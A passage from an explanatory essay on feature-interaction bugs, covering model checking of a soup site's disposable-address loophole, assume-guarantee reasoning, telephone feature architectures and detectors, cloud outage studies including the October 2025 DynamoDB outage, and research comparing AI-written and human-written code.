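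Copy Fail, a better-documented example, is a logic flaw that needs no crash, and ordinary file checks miss it because the file on disk stays the same. The scan still rated it as its most serious finding. In Firefox, an agent reported that an attacker who controlled a web page's process could send an image to the browser's more privileged main process for decoding. This would do damage only if the image decoder also had a flaw, so the agent had to reason about which data the main process should trust.

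Each of these bugs breaks a rule that most software of the same type shares. Users shouldn't be able to change files they may only read, and strangers shouldn't be able to log in. An agent can learn such rules from other programs, so it could probably also recognise many interaction bugs outside security, such as the one where the order and payment services together charge a customer twice. But it couldn't learn the soup company's own rule on disposable addresses from other programs.

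If the company stated that rule, an agent could try sequences of actions on the site and check after each one whether a disposable address had validated an account. This would give the search a clear test of success, much like the search for a working attack. Optimists can fairly call the unstated rule missing information, but the company has to supply it, since more code or computing time would not.

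## The case for checking the combined system against stated properties

Some engineers would write down the rules the whole system must obey, describe how its features behave together, and have a program called a model checker search that description for a way to break a rule. An agent that tries sequences of clicks on the soup company's site may stop before it reaches the spammers' route, and a reviewer may share the author's wrong assumption. A model checker tries every sequence that its model of the site allows, whether a person or an AI wrote or reviewed the features.

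Wayne recommends checking the combined system against stated properties, and reports that Zave recommends it too. Wayne teaches workshops on the method, so he has a commercial interest, but he doesn't oversell it. He calls interaction bugs "a technical problem with a social solution", because the tools only help people who know the business well enough to state its rules.

### The soup site as a model

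A model leaves out everything that has no bearing on the rule. For the soup site, three facts are enough: whether the address on file is ordinary or disposable, whether the account is valid, and which kind of address the last validation email went to. Each fact has two possible values, so the model has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The features become steps from one state to another:

- **Confirm** makes the account valid, provided that the last email went to the address now on file.
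- **Change** switches the address on file and leaves the other two facts alone.
- **Resend** sends a new email to the address on file.

Registration rejects disposable addresses, so every account starts with an ordinary one. That address is not yet valid, and the account's first email has already been sent to it. From there the checker applies every possible step and records each new state it reaches until no new states turn up.

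| Features in the model | Reachable states | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and validation | 2 | Yes |
| The same, plus change | 4 | Yes |
| The same, plus resend | 2 | Yes |
| The same, plus change and resend | 8 | No |

With registration and validation alone, the account is either waiting for validation or valid. The change feature doubles the number of states, since the address on file can now be disposable in both cases. But the only email still went to the ordinary address, so nobody can confirm a disposable one. Resend by itself adds no states because it repeats an email to the same address. With both features, all eight states are reachable, and three steps are enough to break the rule:

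| Step | Address on file | Account valid? | Last email went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ordinary | No | Ordinary |
| Change | Disposable | No | Ordinary |
| Resend | Disposable | No | Disposable |
| Confirm | Disposable | Yes | Disposable |

Wayne's rule forbids the step of confirming a disposable address. A rule against valid accounts with disposable addresses would raise a false alarm as soon as engineers added the feature for changing addresses. With that feature, a user could validate an ordinary address, switch to a disposable one and then press "resend". The company allows this, even though the user ends up in the same final state as the spammer.

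His own model, written in TLA+, a language for describing systems in logic, is more detailed. His checker reaches the violation in six steps. Registration is one step, changing an address takes two (a request and a confirmation), and another step is a second change request that the spammer doesn't need.

Engineers can test a repair the same way. If the site does not switch an account to a disposable address until the account is valid, the model has five reachable states, and no step breaks the rule.

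### What engineers have to write down

Calder and colleagues divide the formal methods in telephone research into three approaches, according to whether engineers describe the system's properties, its behaviour or both.

If developers write only properties, an interaction shows up as a contradiction. In the earlier conflict between call forwarding and Do Not Disturb, a theorem prover can derive from "calls to Bob reach Carol" and "no call reaches Carol" that Alice's call to Bob both does and doesn't reach Carol. This check can run before anyone writes code. It might also have caught the soup company's bug if the requirements had stated that anyone may change their address before validating, that "resend" emails the address on file, and that clicking the latest link always makes the account valid. Together these contradict the rule on disposable addresses.

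If engineers describe only behaviour, the checker looks for general signs of trouble, such as nondeterminism and endless loops. Nondeterminism means that the description allows two different outcomes without settling which one happens. For example, if a customer has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy, each feature would handle a second call differently. As an example of a loop, Zave describes an office worker whose desk phone forwards every call to a mobility service, which sends the call on to wherever she is. When she is at her desk, the service sends the call back to the desk phone, which forwards it to the service again.

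Calder and colleagues suggest that checking behaviour alone may be better at finding interactions nobody predicted, since engineers don't have to anticipate a specific rule. But this approach would miss the soup company's bug, because the site never gets stuck and each click has only one possible result.

The soup model combines both kinds of description, a rule and the features that might break it. The formal test given earlier uses this approach, which can catch bugs that cause no general sign of trouble but requires the most writing and often the most computing. Of the ten studies of this type that Calder and colleagues list, only one searched every state. The others used restricted searches, simulation or random tests, or had no automation.

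### State explosion

The obstacle was the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of components. If n components run side by side and each has up to K states, the combined system can have Kⁿ states. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, call this "state explosion" and consider it the main limitation on model checking in practice. For many kinds of property, the time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of states, so it can also grow exponentially with the number of components.

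One soup account has eight states. Ten accounts have 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combined states, and twenty have more than a billion billion. Engineers don't need to check these accounts together, because one account's address has no effect on another's. But real components often share data or wait for one another, so engineers can't ignore the combinations. A checker also has to store the states it has visited, and Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu say that storing them all is impossible for most realistic systems.

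### Checking one component at a time

The standard response is assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks each component separately but makes it state what it needs from the others. Let M1 and M2 be components, P the property the system should have, and A an assumption about M1's surroundings. The notation ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M1 and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule is:

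1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩: M1 guarantees P whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩: M2 guarantees A without assuming anything.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩: the two running together guarantee P.

On the soup site, let M1 be the code that sends validation emails and confirms accounts, and let M2 be the code that sets the address on file. P is the rule that nobody validates an account with a disposable address. A can be the assumption that the address on file stays non-disposable until the account is validated. Given A, M1 satisfies P because it can only confirm the address on file. Registration guarantees A, but the feature for changing an address doesn't, so the check fails at line 2. Engineers can see this by looking only at the code that sets addresses.

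They could have assumed instead, for example, that validation emails only go to ordinary addresses. The change feature would then pass and the resend feature would fail, so the choice of A determines which feature the engineers have to repair. A failed check also doesn't prove that the system is broken. A site with the change feature but no resend button violates the original A, yet it obeys the company's rule.

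The soup company never wrote down any such assumption. Calder and colleagues quote two researchers who blame many feature interactions on "accidental" correctness. In the same way, resend would have been correct without the change feature, but only by accident.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows how a seemingly harmless change to one component can create a hidden assumption. In its example, two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger, until the numbers are equal. In the original design, each process compares and subtracts in a single step. A programmer then splits this step in the first process, so that it copies b, and later compares the copy with a and subtracts it from a.

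Suppose a is 12 and b is 8. If b dropped to 5 just after the first process copied it, the process would subtract 8, which the original design never allows. This can't happen when these are the only two processes, because the second one changes b only when b is larger than a. The new version is therefore correct only if b doesn't change while a is larger. If nobody writes down that assumption, someone could later add a component that violates it, and every existing process would still match its own description.

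Requiring a component to work in any surroundings doesn't solve the problem. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a queue that exchanges signals with its neighbours. A specification that requires the queue to behave properly even when a neighbour breaks the signalling rules would be difficult or impossible to implement, because a hardware queue can produce unpredictable output if its inputs change at the wrong moment.

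### Circular assumptions

Components often depend on each other. Abadi and Lamport use a small example to show when each one can safely assume what the other guarantees. One process repeatedly copies d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both values start at 0.

Suppose one process guarantees that c will always be 0 if d always is, and a second guarantees that d will always be 0 if c always is. Together they keep both values at 0. If either guarantee failed, there would be a first moment when it did, and at that moment the other would still have held.

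Now suppose the first process guarantees that c will eventually be 1 if d eventually is, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees hold, but both values stay at 0 forever. There is no first moment of failure, since each process is only waiting for the other. Two services would have the same problem if each guaranteed to confirm an order once the other had.

The rule about disposable addresses is a safety property, which means that any violation occurs at a particular moment. Abadi and Lamport make circular reasoning sound for safety properties by requiring that a component's guarantee can fail only after its assumption has failed. Circular reasoning needs more care for properties that require something to happen eventually.

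A sound rule can still be too weak to prove some true properties. Namjoshi and Trefler found this weakness in several rules then in use, mostly for properties of the "eventually" kind. They devised a circular rule that is sound and can prove every true property, and showed how to convert circular proofs into ordinary ones. Their result doesn't include a method for choosing the assumptions.

Finding a good assumption is hard. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that a complete description of M2 always works as the assumption A, but using one saves engineers nothing. A useful assumption is much smaller than M2 but still strong enough to make M1 safe.

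Dardik and Kang (2025) automate part of this in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. They combine assume-guarantee reasoning with a method that, instead of listing states, looks for an inductive invariant. This is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and implies the desired property. On a soup site with the change feature but no resend button, the invariant could be "the last email went to an ordinary address", which proves the rule for any number of addresses. Adding the resend button breaks the proof, because resending can make the statement false.

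For a large system, the invariant becomes complicated because every step of every component has to preserve it. Dardik and Kang instead find a smaller invariant for each component and combine them. One of their examples is a protocol that several databases use to agree on a transaction. In the model, each database obeys whatever order it receives, and may also abort by itself before it reports that it is ready. Without a coordinator, one database could therefore commit the transaction while another aborts it. The coordinator prevents this by ordering a commit only after all the databases are ready, and by never ordering both a commit and an abort. With some manual work, Dardik and Kang also applied the method to a protocol used at the database company MongoDB that no fully automatic tool of this kind could handle.

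Lamport, a founder of the field, doubts that splitting a proof is always worthwhile. His paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* has a section headed "Why Bother?" and another on when decomposition is worth the trouble.

### Controlling interactions through architecture

Zave and the software engineer Michael Jackson designed a structure that controls how telephone features can affect one another, instead of checking each new combination of features. Zave recounts in *Distributed Feature Composition* that they conceived the idea in December 1996.

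Each feature is a separate program, or "box", and the system links the boxes into a chain for every call. A box can pass a signal along unchanged, alter it or stop it. It doesn't need to know which other boxes are in the chain. Suppose that Alice calls Bob, who forwards his calls to Carol, and Carol doesn't want to be disturbed:

1. Alice dials Bob's number. The system adds the boxes for Alice's own features, including a list of numbers that her phone may not call. Bob isn't on the list, so the box passes the request along.
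2. The request reaches Bob's number, and the system adds Bob's boxes. His forwarding box replaces his number with Carol's.
3. The request now has a new destination, so the system adds Carol's boxes. Her Return Call box comes first. It records the caller's number so that she can ring back later, and passes the request along.
4. Carol's Voice Mail box, which she has set to Do Not Disturb, answers the call and offers to record a message. Her phone doesn't ring.

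This avoids the bad interaction that Zave described earlier, in which forwarded calls bypassed Do Not Disturb. Carol's features apply because every call to her number has to go through them, even though Bob's forwarding box contains no code about her preferences.

The order of the boxes also matters. Zimmer and Atlee (2012), in *Ordering Features by Category*, point out that if Voice Mail came before Return Call, Voice Mail would answer the call first and Return Call would never record the number. There are n! ways to order n features, or 3,628,800 for ten, and many telephone switches have hundreds of features.

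To make the ordering manageable, Zimmer and Atlee sorted 352 telephone features into 14 categories, such as blocking, redirecting and billing. A program then looks for an order of categories that satisfies a list of principles. Some principles are compulsory, such as checking users' identities before they can use their features. Others should hold whenever possible, such as keeping a record of calls, which is why Return Call goes before Voice Mail. Zimmer and Atlee think only a human expert can order the features within a category, because their aims are so similar that a program has no basis for choosing.

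AT&T used the architecture in real products. According to Zave, her team delivered eleven advanced features in two months for the first customer trial of CallVantage, an internet telephone service that later served 100,000 customers. Zave is describing a system she helped invent, and she doesn't compare the result with what another design would have achieved. Wayne hasn't seen anyone adapt the architecture outside telecommunications, and says he doesn't fully understand it.

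Hay and Atlee (2000), in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, object that a feature in a chain may miss an event because an earlier one has stopped it, and that engineers may have to revise what each feature stops whenever they add another. They also argue that architecture can't prevent a combination from violating a feature's constraints. If Carol had been on Alice's list of forbidden numbers, Alice's box would still have let the call through at step 1, because the request named only Bob. Zave's *About Feature Interaction* attributes the "most difficult and most mysterious" interactions to features that act in the middle of a call or involve several people or devices.

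### Priorities between features

Hay and Atlee extend the priority rule in Zave's example of busy treatments by letting features react to the same event together. In their design, the system's state is a set of facts, such as who is connected to which call, and a feature is a set of rules for adding or removing facts. If several features try to make conflicting changes, the system uses priorities to choose a compatible subset and carries out only those changes.

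A stricter version also blocks changes that violate a feature's stated constraints. For instance, an emergency-call feature can have a constraint that its connection must never be put on hold. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling hold calls in different ways, but both are classified as "on hold", so the constraint covers them. It also covers any new kind of hold that engineers classify the same way, without any edits to the emergency feature.

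The soup company could have used the same design. If its spam protection had top priority and included a constraint against confirming disposable addresses, the system would have blocked the spammer's last click no matter which features led up to it. But someone would still have had to write that constraint and decide that it outranked a user's wish to validate an account.

### Where the method can fail

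A model checker proves properties of a model, and the code may differ from that model. Calder and colleagues warn that the results have value only if engineers can relate them to the real system. Abadi and Lamport explicitly leave aside the problem of turning a detailed specification into an ordinary program.

A small difference between the model and the code can hide a bug. In the soup model, a validation link works only if the email went to the address now on file. If the programmers forgot to check this, a user could register with an ordinary address, change it to a disposable one and click the original link. The account would become valid with a disposable address on file, even on a site without a resend button. The model with only the change feature would still have four states and no violation. The person who writes the model can also make the same wrong assumption as the person who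 wrote the code.

Another difficulty, which logicians call the frame problem, is describing what a feature leaves unchanged. A description of the address-change feature might say only that it replaces the address on file. This allows the same step to also make the account valid, so the checker could report a violation that can't happen on the real site. In TLA+, modelers avoid this by stating which facts stay the same. Writing this down can reveal a decision that nobody had noticed, such as whether an account should remain valid after its address changes.

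Dardik and Kang automate part of this job. When a step belongs to only one component, their method for combining components leaves the other component's facts unchanged. But the method requires that the components share no variables. The change and resend features both use the address on file, so engineers would have to divide the soup site differently before using the method.

New features also often change the original service on purpose. A basic telephone service might guarantee that anyone who calls an engaged line hears the busy tone. Voice mail breaks that guarantee, and customers buy it for that reason. Adding a feature often makes an earlier conclusion about the system false, whereas adding a fact in ordinary logic never does this. Calder and colleagues call this non-monotonicity. They describe a remedy by Hall that separates the behaviour a feature is meant to add from the background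 behaviour it assumes. This rules out many false alarms, but someone still has to decide which of the old guarantees should survive in the remaining cases.

None of these techniques can check a property that nobody has written down. Without the rule on disposable addresses, the checker would explore all eight states of the soup model and report no error. In 2002, Calder and colleagues judged that most published work was still showing that the methods could work. Finding interactions that nobody had predicted remained the ultimate goal. However, many researchers reported that writing a formal description had forced them to clear up ambiguities in their features.

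The list of rules can be short. Zimmer and Atlee used four compulsory principles and six optional ones to order the categories of 352 telephone features. But they had decades of experience with telephones to draw on, and they left out conflicts between the caller's features and those of the person called. They write that for most of those conflicts, nobody has agreed on what the system should do.

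## How often interaction bugs cause failures in practice

Writing down a system's rules and modelling its features takes skilled people a lot of time, so companies will pay for it only if interaction bugs are common, or rare but damaging enough to justify the expense. The best counts so far come from cloud computing, where separately built systems constantly exchange data and the large providers publish reports on their worst outages.

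### Counts from cloud systems and robots

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examined 55 of these reports: 20 recent ones from Google, 20 from Microsoft, and all 15 that Amazon had published as post-event summaries. It attributed 11 of the incidents (20%) to cross-system interaction failures. Its definition is as strict as the formal one because it requires each system to meet its own specification. It excludes dependency failures, in which one system goes down and another can't handle the outage.

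In one of the 11 incidents, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that Google's User-ID system was using zero resources. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the User-ID system's allowance, causing an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail. The 11 incidents lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them disrupted other services too.

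The 20% is a share of serious incidents, because providers usually report only those. It is also rough, since it comes from 11 cases out of 55, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. The reports also gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their own judgement.

The researchers also studied seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They collected bug reports that named at least two of the systems, kept those that were resolved and rated major or worse, and read a random sample of 360. Of these, 120 described interaction failures. This one-third share doesn't apply to all bugs, because the search only included reports that named at least two systems, but the sample does show where interaction failures occur. In the examples below, Spark and Flink process data, HDFS stores it, and YARN allocates computing resources.

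| Interface | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data (files, tables and streams) | 61 (51%) | HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1. Spark requires a size of zero or more, so the job fails. |
| Management (configuration and monitoring) | 39 (32%) | Flink and YARN interpret the same resource settings differently, and Flink can't get the resources it needs. |
| Control (scheduling, allocation and recovery) | 20 (17%) | Flink repeats its unanswered requests every half second. YARN needs longer than that to answer, and thousands of requests pile up. |

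The mix of control and data failures seems to have changed. In an older collection of bugs from 2011 to 2014, Tang and colleagues found 39 interaction failures among 105 reports, and 69% of those were on the control side. They think data failures have become more common because systems now work with many more kinds of data store. The two collections cover different software, though, so the comparison is rough.

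Of the 120 failures, 89 caused crashes. The researchers conclude that a test that exercised the faulty interaction would usually expose the bug without a special test oracle. This weakens the pessimists' argument that nobody would recognise the wrong result, at least for this kind of software. But crashes are the failures people are most likely to notice and report.

A simple test would have exposed many of these failures, but only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that parts work together, run Spark with another system it depends on. Researchers built a tool to test Spark together with Hive, a system for storing and querying tables, and found 15 new discrepancies, nine of which developers acknowledged.

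In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 1,402 closed bugs in ten projects that use ROS, a common robotics framework. They confirmed that 364 of these, or 26%, were interaction bugs, and analysed 121 of them. In one case, a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle.

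Their definition is much looser. It includes problems with hardware and the robot's surroundings, and even a misspelled channel name that stops one program from receiving another's messages. A misspelling is an ordinary mistake in one component, so the rate under the strict definition must be lower than 26%, perhaps much lower. On the other hand, the researchers found candidates by searching for keywords, which would miss any bug described in other words.

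*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production incidents in systems built from several AI components, such as a document search that feeds a language model. It classifies 24 (16%) as "integration" failures, most often caused by data changing type as it passed between components. But some incidents in its other categories, such as endless retries between components, could also be interaction failures.

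These figures range from 16% to 26%, but they aren't directly comparable because each study counted something different. The looser counts may be too high, since Garvin and Cohen found that most apparent interaction faults were something else. The rate also depends on the project. For example, reviewed changes to the web framework Django almost never interfere with one another. The best-supported conclusion is that interaction failures cause a substantial minority of serious cloud outages.

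### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

One such outage can do a lot of damage. On the night of 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and many services that depend on DynamoDB also failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives enough detail to follow the bug step by step.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses. Behind the name stand many load balancers, machines that spread requests across servers, and they change all the time. AWS therefore updates the addresses automatically, using two kinds of program:

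- The **Planner** monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones that each name should lead to.
- An **Enactor** takes the latest plan and applies it to one name after another. Before starting, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. If another Enactor is updating the same name, it waits and tries again. When it has finished, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

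Three Enactors run independently in separate locations, so that the updates continue if one fails. On 19 October, two of them got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began. It then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took one of the newest plans, applied it quickly to every name, and started its clean-up.
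4. At that moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and applied its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up found that the first one's plan was many generations old, and deleted it. This plan was now the one in use, so every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

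Each program followed its own rule. Checking a plan before applying it is sensible, as is deleting very old plans. Without the clean-up, the old plan would probably have stayed in place until the next update, and customers might have noticed little. Together, the programs broke the system-wide rule that no program may delete the plan in use.

One could still fault the Enactor for checking only once. AWS calls the cause a "latent race condition", a hidden fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The outage might not count as an interaction failure under Tang and colleagues' strict definition, which requires independent systems, because both Enactors belong to the same system. A company that draws its system boundaries differently would get a different count from the same incidents.

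AWS's published cause is this race condition in its automation, not AI-written code.

### How the failure spread

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes into the disruption. The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of it came after the repair.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, was affected next. One of its subsystems keeps a lease on every physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, which was down, so the leases began to expire, and EC2 won't start a new virtual server on a machine without one. When DynamoDB returned, the subsystem tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it finished. Each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the subsystem's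 machines.

By 5:28 a.m. EC2 could launch servers again, but a backlog had built up in the system that connects them to the network. Another service, Network Load Balancer, then started running health checks on servers that weren't connected yet. Healthy servers failed these checks, so the service took them out of use, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity. Engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m.

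Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, was also short of servers by then. Failed health checks had caused some to shut down, and EC2 couldn't replace them fast enough.

Only part of this chain is strictly an interaction failure. EC2's leases expired because DynamoDB was down, which is a dependency failure. The health check failures fit the strict definition better, because it is normally right to remove a server that doesn't respond and to launch one before its network settings arrive. After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

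### Accidents in which no component failed

Engineers outside computing also know failures caused by component interactions well. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) calls them system accidents, a term coined by Perrow. Most models at the time explained accidents as chains of events, usually including a broken part or a human error. On that view, engineers prevent accidents by making each part more reliable or adding spares.

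Her classic case is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

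Every part, including the software, did what its requirements specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Freezing the controls is a reasonable precaution when a plant is running steadily, but it is dangerous just after someone has started a reaction.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is on its own, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. The model therefore starts from constraints, which are rules the system's behaviour must obey. At the reactor, one might be that enough water must flow whenever there is catalyst inside. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint adequately, and investigators examine the design, management and regulation to find out why the existing controls failed to enforce it.

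The DynamoDB outage fits this account closely. The constraint was that the plan in use must not be deleted, and the only control was a check that relied on old information. The spare Enactors, which AWS had added for safety, also made the accident possible, because this race needs at least two Enactors. Leveson warns that redundancy can increase risk in this way. Her example is an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

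She also writes that most software-related accidents have been system accidents, which suggests a much higher share than the 20% in the cloud reports. But the classification depends on the requirements. She counts the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a system accident because its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed. If the requirements had specified that the software should ignore that noise, the same code would have counted as a component failure. An organisation with less detailed requirements will therefore record more interaction failures, even if its software is equally good.

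### AI-written code

Press reports have blamed AI for other Amazon outages. According to the Financial Times, internal Amazon documents linked a series of serious outages partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". *Epistemological Debt* (2026) summarises Amazon's published corrections to press accounts of incidents in December 2025 and March 2026. Amazon blamed the December interruption on misconfigured access controls. It said none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

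No study found so far compares the rate of interaction bugs in AI-written production code with the rate in human-written code. Existing research covers related questions.

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) compiled the most detailed list of what goes wrong, a taxonomy of 87 types of issue, in *AI-Generated Code Issues*. To build it, they searched public GitHub activity up to October 2025 for commits (saved code changes) whose messages blamed an AI tool for a problem. They found 914 matches and kept 230 after removing false positives, duplicates and commits that were no longer available. They also read 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

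None of the 87 types covers interaction bugs as such. The types that concern integration include calling the wrong function of a library (36 instances), passing it the wrong parameters (32), using incompatible library versions (11), mismatched input and output formats (9) and faulty synchronisation (7). Another type is a change that breaks existing code. Most of these are ordinary bugs. In one conversation, for instance, ChatGPT used a key code as if it meant Caps Lock, but in the library it stands for the letter T. Format mismatches and faulty synchronisation are closer to interaction bugs, since each component can be correct by its own rules.

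The search method would also miss most interaction bugs, so the taxonomy can't show that they are rare. A commit counted only if its message described a fix and said that an AI tool had caused the problem. An engineer who closed the soup company's loophole would have had no reason to blame the AI, even if it had written both features, because neither feature was wrong.

Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. About 30% had experienced difficult system integration from AI-generated code, and 36.5% had seen components become too dependent on one another. One respondent described an AI-assisted reorganisation that broke an existing business requirement. The survey didn't measure how often the same problems occur with human-written code.

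Several studies compare AI-generated and human-written code, but for bugs of every kind. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated changes at Google failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but engineers reversed them only about 0.9 times as often. AI-generated code also had 1.15 times the human rate in the study's "interface and coupling burden" category, but 99% of that category consists of two kinds of warning about how files include or define code, so it is a poor measure of interaction bugs.

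*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, reports similar results. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. When humans fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file came from an AI less often than expected by chance. These results are good evidence against the idea that agents simply write worse code, but weaker evidence about interaction bugs, because the change that introduces such a bug may be in a different file from the fix and may have been made years earlier.

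The closest comparison between agents and humans covers breaking changes, such as renaming a function that other code calls. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' file changes in Python projects, against 7.40% of humans'. In maintenance work, agents did worse than humans. They made potentially breaking changes in 6.72% of cases when reorganising code, against 4.36% for humans, and in 9.35% of cases when doing routine chores, against 4.95%.

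Maintenance requires a programmer to know what the rest of the system relies on, so this fits the pessimists' expectations better than the overall figure does. But the tool only compared the code's structure before and after each change. It counted a renamed function even if nothing else used it. It would not have flagged the soup company's change feature, which could let spammers through without renaming or removing anything.

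## What feature-interaction detectors caught and missed

A model checker works only if somebody first states a rule, and the soup company never stated its own. It therefore matters whether any method can find interactions that nobody foresaw. Telephone engineers have worked on this problem the longest. In the 1990s they built automatic detectors, tested them on a shared list of interactions, and began holding contests between them.

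### The telephone benchmark

In 1993, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues published a list of known telephone interactions so that researchers could compare their methods. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) calls it the Bellcore Benchmark, after the telephone research company that published it. The list sorts interactions by cause and by the number of users and network components involved.

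To score a detector, researchers describe each feature in the detector's notation and run the detector on the combinations. They then count the features the notation could describe and the listed interactions the detector reported. Au and Atlee count 23 interactions in the benchmark, among 19 features and six services. Unlike a feature, a service such as basic telephony works by itself.

Joanne Atlee's group at the University of Waterloo had published its notation three years earlier. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, write each feature as a table. This is a simplified version of the one for Calling Number Display, which shows the caller's number when the phone rings:

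| State | Input | Output | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A call arrives | Pass the signal on | Waiting for ring |
| Waiting for ring | The phone is told to ring | Pass the signal on and show the caller's number | Inactive |
| Waiting for ring | Either person hangs up | Pass the signal on | Inactive |

Some features need a fifth column for assertions, such as "this feature is now using the line's bridge". A bridge is equipment that lets one phone handle two calls.

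Each end of a call has a stack of these tables, with basic telephony at the bottom. A signal enters at the top, and each feature can pass it down, change it or consume it. The detector works through the states that a combination of features can reach and looks for four kinds of interaction:

- Two features are waiting for the same signal. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling may both respond to a quick press of the phone's hook, and only one of them can receive it.
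- Two features need equipment that only one can have. The same pair of features both need a bridge, and each line has one.
- One feature uses information that another has changed. Calling Number Display Blocking alters the caller's number and marks it as altered, and the detector notices when Calling Number Display tries to use the marked number.
- A requirement that a feature has stated no longer holds. Originating Call Screening requires that its subscriber only reaches numbers it has checked, and call forwarding can connect the subscriber to an unchecked one.

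Only the fourth check needs a rule about what customers want. The other three look for general signs of interference, so they could in principle expose an interaction that nobody had thought of. But they also report interactions that engineers want. For example, the detector reports Calling Number Display Blocking and Calling Number Display, even though the first is meant to interfere with the second.

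### Eleven of 23 interactions

By 1997, Au and Atlee could describe 15 of the 19 features but only one of the six services, basic telephony. Their detector found 11 of the 23 interactions. They had also added a check for states that a feature can reach alone but not when combined with other features.

| Result | Interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found: one feature controls another or takes its signals | 6 | Call Waiting suppresses the busy signal, so the caller can't use Automatic Callback, which rings back when a busy line is free. |
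| Found: one feature changes another's data | 1 | Calling Number Display receives a blocked number. |
| Found: two features need the same equipment | 1 | Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling both need the bridge. |
| Found: part of a feature becomes unreachable | 3 | Two people forward their calls to each other, and no call ever gets through. |
| Missed: the check for broken requirements was unfinished | 4 | Forwarding gets round Originating Call Screening. |
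| Missed: the notation couldn't describe a feature or service | 7 | Credit-card calling interferes with voice mail. |
| Missed: the interaction depends on timing | 1 | Two people's phones keep calling each other at the same moment. |

The group expected to find the four broken requirements once it finished programming that check. Most of the others were missed because the notation left out parts of the telephone system, such as billing or calls from hotel rooms. The credit-card calling case was missed because the Waterloo model could not represent a customer pressing # during a call to start another without re-entering the card's password. A feature could move basic telephony only along transitions that basic telephony already had, and none led from an active call back to dialling.

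The timing case involves Automatic Callback and Automatic Recall, which returns the last call received. Alice calls Bob, finds the line busy and turns on Automatic Callback. When Bob hangs up, the network starts to connect Alice to him, but at the same moment he uses Automatic Recall to ring her. Each feature reaches a busy line. If both users try again, the same conflict can recur. The tables gave no durations, so the detector could not detect that two actions might coincide.

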